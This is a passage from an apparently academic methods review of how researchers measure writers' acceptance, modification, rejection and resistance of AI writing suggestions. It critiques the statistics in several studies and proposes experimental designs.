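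The published t-value, ignoring its sign, is 2.54. A test based on people would need a t-value of about 2.17 to be significant after Gao and colleagues' correction for three comparisons. If the correlation were 0.5, the t-value would be 2.54 ÷ √1.5 = 2.07, which is too low. The result remains significant only if the correlation is below about 0.37. The paper doesn't report the correlation, but it could well be higher. In CoAuthor, how evenly people took turns with GPT-3 varied greatly between writers and much less between topics, which suggests that people have fairly stable habits.

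Agarwal and colleagues' test of AI share has the same problem, as does their test of acceptance rates. They used a Mann-Whitney test, which counts the pairs in which the Indian value is higher than the American one. The reported count is 10,614, but 36 Indians and 29 Americans form only 1,044 pairs. The test must have compared texts instead of people, since the 144 Indian and 116 American texts form 16,704 pairs. The gap of eleven percentage points may still be real, since Gao and colleagues found a larger one.

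Fu and colleagues analyzed completion time by person, and length and grammar by reply. Their tests of completion time have 78 degrees of freedom, which matches 80 people, while their tests of length and grammar have 238, which matches 240 replies.

A simple solution is to average each person's texts before testing. Another is to keep all the texts but calculate standard errors that allow for similarity between texts by the same person. *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024) used the second method for 131 people who each wrote three essays.

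### How often people change what they accept

An accepted suggestion that the writer later rewrites seems like weaker evidence of overreliance than one left untouched, so researchers also measure how often writers modify suggestions. However, they don't agree on what to divide by. In the fish curry log, the writer saw three suggestions, accepted one and changed it. The modification rate is 33% if we divide by suggestions shown, and 100% if we divide by suggestions accepted.

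Gao and colleagues define the modification rate as the number of accepted suggestions that the writer modified, divided by the number of suggestions shown. It can't exceed the acceptance rate, because both have the same denominator and a writer can't modify a suggestion without accepting it. But in the group without charts, the modification rate was 0.114 and the acceptance rate was 0.087. In the group that saw its own answers beside the AI's, the rates were 0.068 and 0.065. Gao and colleagues must have calculated the modification rate differently from how they defined it. They may have divided by the number of accepted suggestions instead.

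The modification rate fell significantly, from 0.114 to 0.042, among people who answered the questions before seeing the charts. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may have fallen because people accepted fewer suggestions. That would make sense if the rate is a share of the suggestions shown. If it is a share of the suggestions accepted, the drop would mean that people left more of what they accepted unchanged, which looks more like increased reliance. Without knowing which denominator was used, a reader can't tell whether the charts made people more or less careful with the text they accepted.

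Agarwal and colleagues instead recorded whether the writer changed at least one suggestion in a text. Indian participants did so in 63.5% of their texts and Americans in 59.4%. The researchers reported that the difference was highly significant, with a large effect size, and concluded that the suggestions suited Indian participants less well.

The significance comes from a mistake in the test. The researchers estimated the uncertainty of each percentage by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the data and recalculating the percentage. Across 100 samples per country, the percentages had a standard deviation of 4.2 points for Indians and 4.8 for Americans. These standard deviations already measure the uncertainty of the two percentages. Combining them gives an uncertainty of √(4.2² + 4.8²) = 6.4 points for the difference, which is larger than the 4.1-point difference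 itself. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about half the time.

Agarwal and colleagues instead ran a t-test on the bootstrap results, as if the 100 percentages per country were 100 new observations. This gave a t-value of 6.48. With 10,000 bootstrap samples per country, the t-value would have been about 65, even with no more writing from participants. The p-value therefore depends on how many samples the researchers chose to draw.

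Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret, because people who accept more suggestions have more opportunities to change one. If everyone changes 16% of the suggestions they accept, someone who accepts five per text will change at least one in 58% of texts, and someone who accepts six will do so in 65%. Accepting one more suggestion per text would therefore produce a larger gap than the one in the experiment, even if the suggestions suited everyone equally well.

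Both studies counted an accepted suggestion as modified if it did not appear word for word in the finished essay. Correcting a capital letter therefore counted as much as deleting the whole suggestion, and neither measure shows how much work the writer did.

### Text from outside chatbots

AI share counts all text that didn't come from an accepted suggestion as the writer's. If a participant asks ChatGPT for an essay in another window and pastes it in, the AI share is 0, the same as for someone who wrote every word alone. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) notes that no public dataset captures this kind of writing, so the study simulated 400 sessions in which pasted AI text made up 90 to 98% of the document.

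How often participants use outside AI tools depends heavily on where researchers recruit. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two websites for paid studies, and recorded copying and pasting. They flagged people who copied a question and pasted in outside text of at least ten words, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. CoAuthor's writers also came from Mechanical Turk, but they took part before ChatGPT existed.

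People may be more tempted to use AI for longer writing tasks than for a short survey. For *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), researchers asked 168 people on Prolific to summarise scientific abstracts, with no instructions about AI. A program trained to recognise AI text classified 55% of the summaries as AI-written when the person had copied text, and 9% when they hadn't. About half had copied text, so the program classified roughly a third of all summaries as AI-written. Welzel and Vincent excluded 13% of their sample for using outside AI tools, even though their instructions had explicitly forbidden such tools. They identified these participants by examining pasted text and completion times.

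Asking people afterwards whether they used AI is not reliable. None of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants reported using it, although there were signs in the logs that some had. Researchers may also fail to notice AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, 44 of 100 who had collected written answers online said they had seen AI-generated ones. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, perhaps because they were better at noticing such answers.

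Blocking paste, as Agarwal and colleagues did, removes the easiest way to add text from an outside chatbot, but participants can still use AI in other ways. When Xu and Malkin blocked paste on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. Keystroke data was missing for 13.7%, which suggests that they had disabled part of the survey's code. Many others gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. A participant can also retype a chatbot's answer, and a log that records only key presses and suggestions would show this as ordinary typing.

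Participants' use of outside chatbots probably doesn't explain the drop in AI share that Gao and colleagues found. If 8% of the charts-only group had used a chatbot instead of the suggestions, and nobody in the group without charts had, the average share would have fallen by about 0.03, but it fell by 0.126. Outside use is a greater risk when an experiment makes the built-in assistant annoying or untrustworthy, because participants then have a reason to switch.

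Dhillon and colleagues prevented this by watching participants in more than 100 hours of video sessions, with cameras on and screens shared. The process was slow, and 131 of the 890 people who expressed interest took part in the main study. Being watched may also affect how people use the permitted assistant, since they are probably less comfortable pressing Tab for a whole paragraph while a researcher looks on.

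## Rejected and ignored suggestions

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, writers did not accept 10,539 of the 12,015 suggestions that appeared. The researchers call these suggestions rejected, though writers are unlikely to have read and decided against most of them. Writers pressed Escape to reject only 0.6% of them, or about 63 suggestions in 260 texts. They dismissed the rest by continuing to type, and 68.8% of all the rejected suggestions disappeared within half a second.

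Reading ten words takes about two and a half seconds at an ordinary speed, so a writer can read perhaps two in half a second. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these suggestions were dismissed in the flow of writing, "perhaps without being fully considered". But two words can be enough to judge a suggestion, as when someone writing about an aunt's fish curry sees "pizza".

The small number of Escape presses doesn't show that participants rarely rejected suggestions, because they were instructed to reject a suggestion by either continuing to type or pressing Escape. Continuing to type also adds to the text, so a writer who knows what to write next has little reason to press Escape.

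### Three rejection rates from one log

Writers may leave a suggestion unaccepted because they read it and refused it, read it and set it aside, only glimpsed it, or never saw it. The next key press can also make a suggestion obsolete before the writer can read it, which is probably common when software reacts quickly. In Agarwal's experiment, the writer might already have been moving to press the next key when a suggestion appeared.

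Here is an invented session with ten suggestions. The log contains only the last two columns.

| What happened | Suggestions | Time on screen | Key pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer read it and accepted it | 2 | 1.5 and 1.8 s | Tab |
| Writer read it and refused it | 1 | 0.9 s | Escape |
| Writer read it and set it aside | 1 | 2.4 s | Next letter |
| Writer was rereading an earlier sentence and never saw it | 1 | 3.0 s | Next letter |
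| Writer glimpsed a word or two | 2 | 0.4 s each | Next letter |
| Writer was already pressing the next key | 3 | 0.1 to 0.2 s | Next letter |

The rejection rate depends on which of these events the researcher counts. The same three rules can be applied to the published figures from Agarwal's experiment.

| Rule | Invented session | Agarwal's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything not accepted | 8 of 10 (80%) | 10,539 of 12,015 (88%) |
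| Count only suggestions visible for over 500 ms | 3 of 5 (60%) | about 3,290 of 4,760 (69%) |
| Count only Escape | 1 of 10 (10%) | about 63 of 12,015 (0.5%) |

(The 69% assumes that every accepted suggestion was on screen for more than half a second.)

In the invented session, the writer read four suggestions properly and turned down two, a rejection rate of 50%. None of the three rules gives this figure. The 500 ms rule comes closest, but it includes the suggestion that the writer never saw, which was on screen longer than any other. The Escape rule is hardly usable for inline suggestions, because it mostly measures whether people press a key they don't need.

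### Ignoring a suggestion before it exists

Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, studied an editor that shows a small tag in the margin when it has a suggestion. The tag has an emoji and a name, such as "Evidence Partner", and the writer has to click it to read the suggestion. If the writer keeps typing, the tag fades after 15 seconds. Sixteen people at a large software company used the editor for a week and could create their own partners by describing what help each should give and when.

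The writers ignored 641 of the 1,100 tags, or 58%. This isn't comparable with the 88% rejection rate in Agarwal's experiment, because someone who ignores a tag has seen at most a name and so can't be judging the suggestion. The suggestion may not even have existed yet, since the tag appeared as soon as the software had chosen a partner and the model then took about eight seconds to write the text.

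A writer who ignores a tag has instead decided not to look at the suggestion. One writer recalled skipping tags with the thought "No, I'm good", and another read suggestions when there was time or when they seemed necessary. Writers ignored 64% of the tags that appeared after a pause in typing, 56% of those at the end of a sentence, and 35% of those that appeared after they had selected some text. A writer who pauses may be stuck or may be concentrating, whereas one who selects a passage probably already plans to work on it. The comparison isn't controlled, because the writers chose the triggers for their partners.

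The writers opened the other 459 tags. In 244 cases they then had the partner insert or revise text, and they kept the result 206 times. Zhang and colleagues classify the remaining 215 opened tags as "inspiring". But this category seems to include every suggestion that a writer opened without asking for text, so it would include cases where the writer read a suggestion, found it useless and went back to writing. Such cases are the most like an ordinary rejection, and the published counts don't separate them from cases where the suggestion helped.

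The rejection rate depends on what counts as a rejection. Writers ignored 58% of the interventions, which appeared as tags, and 81% of the interventions led to no accepted text. When writers asked for generated text, they discarded it 16% of the time.

### Why writers turned suggestions down

In the replay interviews by Bhat and colleagues, some writers rejected suggestions because they disagreed with them. One found a suggestion about social media "more negative than I wanted to be". The same writer also rejected a point because they had no personal experience of it, and didn't think it was "a fair comment for me to make".

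Other writers wanted to keep their own voice. One said, "this suggestion is fine, but I'd rather articulate in my own way". Another cared about originality and thought the assistant offered only an average view of social media. A trained writer who wanted to begin with a summary found the suggestions disruptive because the assistant "jumped right into examples, so that was too early".

Researchers can't distinguish these cases using a log, although the cases have different implications. A better model might have satisfied the writer who disagreed with the suggestion, but perhaps not the one who thought it was fine and still preferred their own words. The trained writer might have accepted the same examples two paragraphs later.

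The interviews probably overrepresent rejections that writers had thought about. The interviewers paused the replay at moments that stood out, and the editor waited two seconds before showing a suggestion, so writers had usually stopped typing by then. When a suggestion vanishes after 0.3 seconds, the writer may have no reason to give for rejecting it.

### What a high rejection rate can mean

When a writer reads ten suggestions and rejects nine, the interpretation depends on the suggestions and the task. If the writer is describing their favourite food, fish curry, and the rejected suggestions are about pizza and sushi, almost anyone would reject them, so the high rate mainly reflects poor suggestions. If the writer is requesting two weeks' leave and the rejected suggestions are accurate and polite, rejecting them takes extra time and gains little, which is underreliance if the goal is to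 finish a routine email. In a personal essay, the same nine rejections could reflect the writer's independence and wish to keep their own voice.

Researchers can distinguish the first explanation from the other two by having people judge the suggestions, or by giving the same writers better suggestions. They need to know what the writer wanted from the text to choose between the other two.

A high rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean that a writer works independently of the assistant, because a writer who sees many suggestions can ignore most of them and still accept a lot of text, as Agarwal's participants did.

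### Finding out what writers saw

Researchers could leave the display unchanged and publish how long each suggestion was visible, so that readers can apply their own cut-off. This would be less disruptive than keeping every suggestion on screen for a minimum time, such as one second, even if the writer keeps typing. Inline text appears where the next words should go, so holding it there would get in the way. One of Bhat's interviewees already felt that the suggestions "just throw themselves at me". The tags in Zhang's editor can stay for 15 seconds because they are in the margin, but they don't show the suggested text.

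Another remedy is to make writers accept or reject each suggestion explicitly. This ensures that each decision is recorded, but not that it is careful. When Tao and colleagues asked students to justify their decisions about revisions, some reasons for rejecting were as vague as the reasons for accepting. Of the reasons for rejecting a suggested structure, eight were that it didn't fit the task and five were only disagreement. With inline suggestions, having to choose would also interrupt writers every few seconds, and some might start pressing the same key each time just to continue.

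Edwards and Togelius (2026), in *Nonslop*, used a browser game that forbids players to accept suggestions. In the game's story, an AI system of the future is studying what remains of human individuality. Players answer prompts while a small language model suggests the next word. Using a suggested word sets off visual effects and adds to a tally of violations, and in hard mode the game blocks the word, so players could hardly accept suggestions out of habit without noticing. The 74 players wrote 214 texts.

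However, the game also changes what a refusal means. A player describing the sky might want to write "blue", see that the model has suggested it, and choose another word to obey the rules. This would look like resistance in the log, although the suggestion had changed what the player wrote.

Eye tracking gives the best evidence of whether someone looked at a suggestion. Li and Feit (2025), in *How We Type with Word Suggestions*, used it with people copying and composing text on their own phones, where the keyboard offers a list of words. Li and Feit (2026) summarise such data in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry*, reporting that typists check the list more often than they pick from it and sometimes type out a word that the list already offers. An ordinary log would show only typing in both cases.

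Typing out a suggested word can be sensible, even though it looks like underreliance. Selecting a suggestion can take up to three times as much effort as an ordinary key press, so it isn't worth doing when only one or two letters are left to type.

It is harder to detect whether a writer has read a sentence suggested at the cursor than whether they have checked a list of single words, because the writer may be looking at the cursor anyway. In *EyeLLM*, Singh, Torrance and Chukharev (2025) describe a method that could help. They recorded the eye movements of 30 students who each wrote two texts without suggestions. The editor matched every fixation, a moment when the eye rests on one spot, to a word in the text, and adjusted for scrolling and edits. They counted three or more consecutive fixations moving from left to right along a line as sustained reading. A researcher could apply the same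 rule to inline suggestions, classifying those with no fixations as unseen, those with one or two as glimpsed, and those with a run of three or more as read.

The data from Singh and colleagues also show why the time a suggestion stays on screen is a poor measure of how long the writer spends reading it. Writers often look back over their own text when they pause. In the 822 pauses the researchers analysed, writers looked at an average of eleven words they had already written, not counting common words such as "the". The researchers selected pauses that included this kind of reading, so the average doesn't show how common it is. But a grey suggestion could stay at the cursor throughout such a pause without the writer reading it.

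Researchers have also used eye tracking to study feedback on finished drafts. *Attention Allocation in L2 Learners' Writing Feedback* (Cao, Chen and Wei, 2025) compared how second-language writers attend to comments from AI and from teachers. The method has two drawbacks for measuring rejection. People who know a camera is tracking their eyes may read suggestions more dutifully than they would at home, and a fixation doesn't prove that the writer understood the words.

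Researchers can also ask writers what they noticed. Thinking aloud during the task doesn't necessarily change the text writers produce, but *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) warns that prompting them too often can slow them down. In an editor that shows suggestions when writers pause, slower writing would also bring up more suggestions and leave them on screen longer, which would change the rejection rate.

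Replay interviews avoid this problem because they take place after the writing. But Bhat and colleagues asked questions such as "What did this suggestion make you think?", which assumes the writer noticed the suggestion. If the replay shows a suggestion the writer overlooked the first time, the writer may give a plausible reason for a decision they never made.

A recognition test would be less leading. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) had 62 people write announcements and posts with a chatbot, then asked them multiple-choice questions about the content of their finished drafts. The 1,187 answers showed which information people had taken in. A program predicted the results from mouse and keyboard traces with a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. Logs can therefore contain evidence of attention beyond which key the writer pressed.

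Mei and colleagues tested only information that reached the final draft, but a similar test could work for rejected suggestions. After the session, researchers could show the writer a mix of suggestions that had appeared and others that had not, and ask which ones they recognised. Someone who does no better than chance either never took the suggestions in or has forgotten them. A surprise test couldn't affect the first session, but the same people would probably read the suggestions more carefully in a second session.

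## Effort spent resisting suggestions

Rejecting a suggestion takes effort that rejection rates don't measure. This effort matters for overreliance because people may accept mediocre text if rejecting it is harder than accepting it. One of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed found it more work to come up with a sentence "than to read it, decide if I agree with it".

Suppose someone has typed "My favourite food is" while thinking of an aunt's fish curry, and sees "pizza because it is so versatile" suggested in grey. The writer reads the suggestion and has to decide against it. By then they may have lost the thought about the aunt, and recovering it takes time. A suggestion close to what the writer meant takes a different kind of effort to resist. If it is "because it reminds me of home" and the writer had the same idea but wants to put it their own way, they have to find different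 words.

These four burdens on the writer can vary separately. A writer can easily reject the suggestion "pizza" but might still forget about the aunt because of it. No existing measure isolates the effort of recovering a lost thought, and existing measures capture the other three burdens only partly.

| Measure | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Delay before the next key press | Reading and deciding, when people copy a set sentence |
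| Time with suggestions on screen | Reading and deciding, for accepted and refused suggestions alike |
| Workload questionnaire | All four costs, combined in ratings of the whole task |
| Writing speed per accepted suggestion | Rewording, but only after the writer has accepted |
| Violations of a ban on suggested words | Whether people found different words, but not how hard it was |

### Delay before the next key press

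Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, had nine people type 42 set sentences on a keyboard, both with and without inline suggestions. They then paired key presses in which the same person pressed the same key after the same letters, once with a suggestion on screen and once without. For example, someone copying "sorry, i'll call later" who has typed as far as "ca" must next press "l". If that takes 190 milliseconds with a suggestion and 150 without, the suggestion has added 40 milliseconds.

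Pairing removes the effect of differences between fast and slow typists and between easy and awkward keys. In 3,968 pairs, a suggestion added an average of 21 milliseconds. It added about 9 milliseconds if it matched what the person was about to type and about 50 if it didn't. Longer suggestions did not add significantly more. Reading one word usually takes around a quarter of a second, so people must have read the suggestions while typing or hardly read them at all.

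The pairs exclude accepted suggestions, because people accepted them by pressing Tab, a key they had no reason to press without a suggestion. The delays therefore occurred when people kept typing, which makes them relevant to resistance. Participants in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues saw an average of 46 suggestions per text, so delays of 50 milliseconds each would have added only 2.3 seconds to a text that took nearly three minutes.

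But the 50 milliseconds were measured while people copied sentences. Someone who loses their place while copying can look at the sentence again, but someone composing a sentence may have it only in their head. One of Bhat's interviewees was "trying to frame a sentence in my mind" when a suggestion appeared. Another described stopping to think of what to write next, seeing a suggested sentence appear, and realising that "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing".

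The measurement also stops at the next key press, but a writer who loses an idea might finish the current word at normal speed and then pause for ten seconds at the end of the sentence, or might never write the idea down. An average can also hide rare, long interruptions. If 49 suggestions cause no delay and one stops the typist for two and a half seconds, the average delay is also 50 milliseconds.

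Chitnis and colleagues put the measured delays into a simulation of an ideal typist, who makes no mistakes and accepts every correct suggestion. The fastest policy was to show the model's best guess every time, however unlikely it was to be right. But the researchers point out that real users don't prefer constant suggestions, so typing speed can't be all that people care about.

### Pauses in free writing

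Bhat and colleagues estimated how long people spend evaluating suggestions while writing their own opinions, using 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment with opinionated assistants. Writers with an assistant spent about 250 seconds on an essay, and a suggestion was on screen for 109 to 112 of those seconds. People writing without AI also pause, so the researchers simulated when suggestions would have appeared in their sessions. The simulated suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds. The researchers conclude that writers with an assistant spent at least the remaining 37 to 42 seconds evaluating suggestions.

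The 40 seconds is far more than the 2.3 seconds calculated from copying, but it includes time spent on suggestions that people accepted, not just time spent resisting them. The assistant in that experiment also displayed its text letter by letter, and writers accepted it one word at a time, so they probably spent some of the 40 seconds waiting and pressing keys. "At least" is therefore too strong.

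The total writing time also suggests that suggestions cost time. On average, 31% of the essay text came from the assistant, yet the essays took only about 7.5% less time than those written without AI. (The p-values for this saving, 0.029 and 0.017, need checking, because the test reports 1,512 degrees of freedom, more than the number of sessions.)

*Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, a newer analysis of pauses, reexamined the CoAuthor logs. After accepting a suggestion, writers paused for a median of 2.8 seconds, nineteen times their usual gap between key presses. They may have spent this pause rereading the suggestion or planning what to write next, but they can't have spent it refusing the suggestion, because they had just accepted it.

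Sessions with at least three accepted suggestions had 3.3 long pauses per 100 logged events, compared with 1.5 in sessions with fewer. Writers chose how often to use the assistant, and those who used it more may have been stuck more often, so the difference doesn't establish that suggestions interrupted them. Accepting text also reduces the number of key presses in the log, which raises the rate of pauses per event. GPT-3 wrote 27% of the text in CoAuthor, and removing that share of key presses would by itself raise a rate of 1.5 to about 2.

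A single pause is even harder to interpret. *IRIS* (2026), which describes software for exploring a document's history, treats a long pause before a burst of text as planning. That is reasonable when someone is writing without an assistant. If a suggestion was on screen, the same pause could mean that the writer was interested in it, struggling to refuse it, or trying to remember what they had wanted to say.

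Short times are just as ambiguous. A writer who has practised ignoring grey text can dismiss it within half a second, and so can one who never looked at it. People also become faster when they stop resisting. One of Bhat's interviewees read the suggestions in full until about the fourth sentence, then began to trust the assistant and pressed Tab without reading to the end. Another interviewee tried to type fast enough to keep suggestions away, which is hard work but leaves no pause.

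*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) cites a review of 76 studies that recommends measures such as keystroke timing as objective alternatives to questionnaires. Timing may well show that a writer is under mental load, but it can't show whether the load comes from resisting a suggestion or from thinking about how to use it.

### Asking writers how hard it was

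The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire from 1988 in which people rate the mental demand, physical demand and time pressure of a task they have just finished, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers often average the six ratings into one score.

Welzel and Vincent used a version of it with their 47 participants. In the analytical task, participants judged whether a character in a short story had made a wise decision, and the AI suggestion was a complete answer. In the creative task, they rewrote the ending from another character's point of view, and the suggestion was an outline.

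| Task | Measure | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Effort | 5.09 | 4.79 | 0.51 |
| Analytical | Average of six ratings | 3.61 | 3.38 | 0.36 |
| Analytical | Minutes taken | 15.2 | 18.2 | 0.31 |
| Creative | Effort | 4.92 | 5.74 | 0.04 |
| Creative | Average of six ratings | 3.65 | 3.95 | 0.25 |
| Creative | Minutes taken | 16.3 | 20.9 | 0.18 |

Only one of the 14 comparisons of ratings was significant, the one for effort in the creative task. If AI made no difference, 14 independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about half the time.

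The higher effort may also come from who was in which group. Each person had AI help with only one task, so the 23 people who had it for the creative task did the analytical task without it. In both tasks, they reported more effort, mental demand, time pressure and insecurity than the other 24 people. Perhaps they found the work harder in general, or tended to choose higher numbers.

Averaging the AI effect over the two tasks cancels this difference between the groups and leaves an increase in effort of about 0.26 points, about a third of the 0.82 in the creative task alone. But the average is only valid if AI had the same effect in both tasks, and an outline may well require more work from a writer than a finished answer. The design can't separate a difference between the groups from a difference in AI's effect between the tasks.

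Welzel and Vincent suggest that AI may shift effort from producing text to evaluating it, and that deciding whether to follow or resist a well-formed suggestion can be demanding. This is plausible, but NASA-TLX can't test it because people use it to rate the whole task. A high effort rating could come from resisting the outline or from attempting a more ambitious story because of it.

More specific questions would help measure this effort. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes a questionnaire for people who write in a second language with AI, tested on groups of 241 and 305. It has separate ratings for managing prompts, critically evaluating the output, integrating it, and the writer's own composing. The ratings for critical evaluation come fairly close to measuring the effort of deciding whether to accept a suggestion. None of the four categories covers returning to a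 thought after an interruption, which matters more with inline suggestions than with a chatbot that waits for a prompt.

Usability ratings are a poor substitute for measuring the effort of resisting suggestions, because people may like a tool that distracts them. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* reported in 2022 that suggestions could distract writers and change their plans. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, 401 people wrote about gratitude. Some had inline suggestions, while others had a side panel with questions that appeared on request or after 20 seconds without typing. People rated the inline version as more usable, even though its suggestions sometimes disrupted their writing. Total writing time couldn't show much of this disruption, because everyone had to write for at least 15 minutes.

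### Repairing accepted suggestions

Some writers accept a suggestion and then reword it, which postpones the work of finding different words. Indian participants wrote more slowly per accepted suggestion, and one explanation Agarwal and colleagues give is that these participants may have had to put more mental effort into modifying suggestions that didn't suit them.

Comparing each country with its no-AI baseline avoids the measure's bias against people who accept many suggestions. Indian participants finished each text 99 seconds faster with suggestions, and 53% of their text came from the assistant, so they saved 1.9 seconds per percentage point of AI-written text. Americans saved 71 seconds and took 42% of their text from the assistant, or 1.7 seconds per point. But as a proportion of the time each group needed without AI, Americans saved more, at 0.73% per point compared with 0.67% for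 Indians.

These rough figures don't suggest that Indian participants spent much extra time on repairs. In their own regression, Agarwal and colleagues also found no significant difference between the countries in time saved (p = 0.34).

Even a better version of this measure would exclude the people who resist most, because calculating a score for someone who refuses every suggestion would mean dividing by zero.

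A log can show repairs more directly. In the invented log about fish curry, the writer accepted "because it reminds me of home" and replaced "home" 2.5 seconds later. Adding up the time spent changing accepted text would measure the effort of repairs in seconds.

*Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* comes close to measuring this effort by counting deleted characters. CoAuthor's writers deleted 7.2% of the characters that came from GPT-3 and 9.6% of those they had typed themselves, so they reworked the assistant's text less than their own. But they had asked for suggestions and chosen each one from a list, and text that appears unrequested might need more repair.

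### A game that bans suggested words

In the browser game by Edwards and Togelius, players must find a different word whenever the model predicts the one they want. After each space, the model lists its five most likely next words. The game drops very common words such as "the" and displays the most likely of the rest. A second model scores the finished text for relevance, grammar and coherence, and players with enough points move up a level.

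Of the 214 texts from 74 players, 73.8% had no violations and 7.5% had more than one. Edwards and Togelius conclude that people are willing to do without AI suggestions when accepting them isn't the default, and that the wide use of commercial assistants may owe more to interface design than to preference. The result is weak evidence for these conclusions because the game's rules penalised players for using suggestions. The sample was also unusual, since only 141 of the 303 people who tried to load the game could run it.

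The number of violations varied greatly by prompt type. The totals in the last column are the averages multiplied by the number of texts.

| Type of prompt | Texts | Violations per text | Total violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 17 | 0.118 | 2 |
| Observational | 43 | 0.163 | 7 |
| Personal | 45 | 0.222 | 10 |
| Philosophical | 8 | 0.375 | 3 |
| Explanatory | 67 | 0.791 | 53 |

Players committed almost seven times as many violations per text when explaining something as when writing creatively. But the creative texts contained only two violations, and two more would have halved that ratio.

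Edwards and Togelius suggest that players may want the model's help more when a question seems to have a right answer. But players could also match the model's suggestions more often on these questions by coincidence. Someone explaining why it rains will probably need the words "water" and "clouds", which a language model can easily predict. The game counts a violation whether the player took the word from the screen or was about to type it anyway. To find out how often players match suggestions by coincidence, researchers could run the model in the background for players who see no suggestions and count how often they type the predicted word.

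The counts also aren't adjusted for length, although every extra word is another chance to match a suggestion. Edwards and Togelius sorted the players into three groups with a clustering program. The 54 "minimalists" had 0.28 violations each and the 12 "selective adopters" had 2.08, over seven times as many. But the minimalists wrote about two texts of 9 words each, while the selective adopters wrote about three of 41 words each. Their rates per 100 words were therefore nearly the same, at roughly 1.4 violations for the minimalists and 1.6 for the selective adopters.

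The remaining eight players had about 5.7 violations per 100 words and committed more than half of all violations. If they happened to answer mostly explanatory prompts, they could account for part of the gap between prompt types.

Above all, the game records whether players avoid the suggested word, but not how much effort this takes. A player who never thought of the word and one who spent ten seconds finding a replacement would both have zero violations. The seven players who answered a survey afterwards described strategies such as using synonyms, restructuring sentences and choosing more emotionally specific words. These strategies take effort, which the violation count misses when they succeed. In hard mode, which blocks the suggested word, researchers could time how long players take to replace a blocked word and compare this with how long they take over words the game accepts.

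### Paying people to be original

People may also resist an assistant's text because they expect a reward for doing so. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* reports a trial in which 200 people wrote short stories of 250 to 350 words, half of them with a chatbot. Some expected a bonus for originality and others for technical quality, such as clear organisation and correct grammar. The researchers measured adoption as the fraction of ten-word sequences in the final story that had first appeared in the chatbot's output.

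Of the 100 people who had a chatbot, 37 had an adoption score below 0.2 and 27 had one above 0.8. Offering people a bonus for originality shifted them toward low adoption, and their stories differed more from one another.

People rewarded for originality still used the chatbot. At similar levels of adoption, they wrote more prompts and spent up to 50% more time writing them than people rewarded for quality. Even low adopters sent nearly three prompts on average and spent about three minutes composing them. Almost everyone (91%) asked for a complete draft at least once. People can therefore have low adoption scores even after a lot of work with the chatbot, including reading and discarding drafts.

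Only some of the low adoption was resistance. One participant objected to using AI in creative writing "as a novelist myself", and another ignored the chatbot because using it felt too easy, turning down help they could have used. Others thought its drafts were bad, so rejecting them took no willpower.

The trial shows that people's reliance depends partly on what they expect to gain. With a flat fee, as in Agarwal's experiment, writing something more distinctive earns nothing extra. However, the trial's two bonuses also differed in size and in how many people could earn them. People in the originality group competed for payments of $2 to $7, promised only to the top quarter, whereas any number of people in the quality group could earn $2.50 for an A. Competition may explain some of the extra prompting. The researchers had planned their main comparison of the stories in advance, but their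 analysis of how people used the chatbot was exploratory.

### An experiment to isolate the cost

Inline suggestions appear when people stop typing, often to think, so comparing pauses with and without suggestions in an ordinary session is misleading. To avoid this problem, the software could request a suggestion whenever the writer paused for a second, but display only half of them, chosen at random. The two sets of pauses would then be alike on average except for what was on screen. If writers took an average of 9.5 seconds to finish the sentence when they saw a suggestion and 8 seconds when it was hidden, displaying a suggestion would add an average of 1.5 seconds.

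Accepted suggestions complicate the comparison between displayed and hidden suggestions, because they save typing. Researchers can't simply exclude them, because the remaining displayed suggestions would all be ones writers refused, while the hidden ones would include some they would have accepted. One solution is to disable accepting and tell writers so. Writers would then have to keep typing past every suggestion, although they may find suggestions less tempting when they can't accept them.

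A separate group should write without any suggestions. Writers in the main group might still be thinking about an earlier suggestion when a later one is hidden, or they might type faster to keep the next one from appearing. Comparing their pauses before hidden suggestions with similar pauses in the separate group would show how large these effects are.

The same experiment could separate the four kinds of effort. At some pauses, the software could display grey bars the length of a suggestion instead of words. Any delay from the bars would be time spent noticing something, and the extra delay from real words would be time spent reading and deciding. To time the search for different words, the software could forbid writers from using the predicted word at certain pauses and show them that word beforehand at only half of those pauses.

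The effort of recovering a lost thought is the hardest to measure, because the log doesn't record the thought. At randomly chosen pauses, the software could ask writers to note their next point in three or four words, hide the note, and then either show a suggestion or not. Researchers could check how often the point appeared in the text and how long it took. Writing a point down makes it easier to remember, so this method would probably underestimate how many thoughts suggestions make writers forget.

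## Influence from suggestions that were never accepted

Besides making a writer forget a point, a refused suggestion can give them a new one. In the fish curry example, suppose the writer sees "because it reminds me of home", keeps typing without accepting it, and then writes a paragraph about their mother's kitchen. The acceptance rate and the AI share would both be 0, even though the suggestion may have determined the paragraph's topic.

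Some of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed described this kind of influence. One had rejected a suggestion but kept thinking about it, "wanting to put my spin on". Another said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would never have come to mind without the assistant. A third disagreed with a suggestion so much that "it made me want to push back at it", and wrote about the same topic from the opposite side, so the suggestion determined the topic even though the writer didn't defer to it at all.

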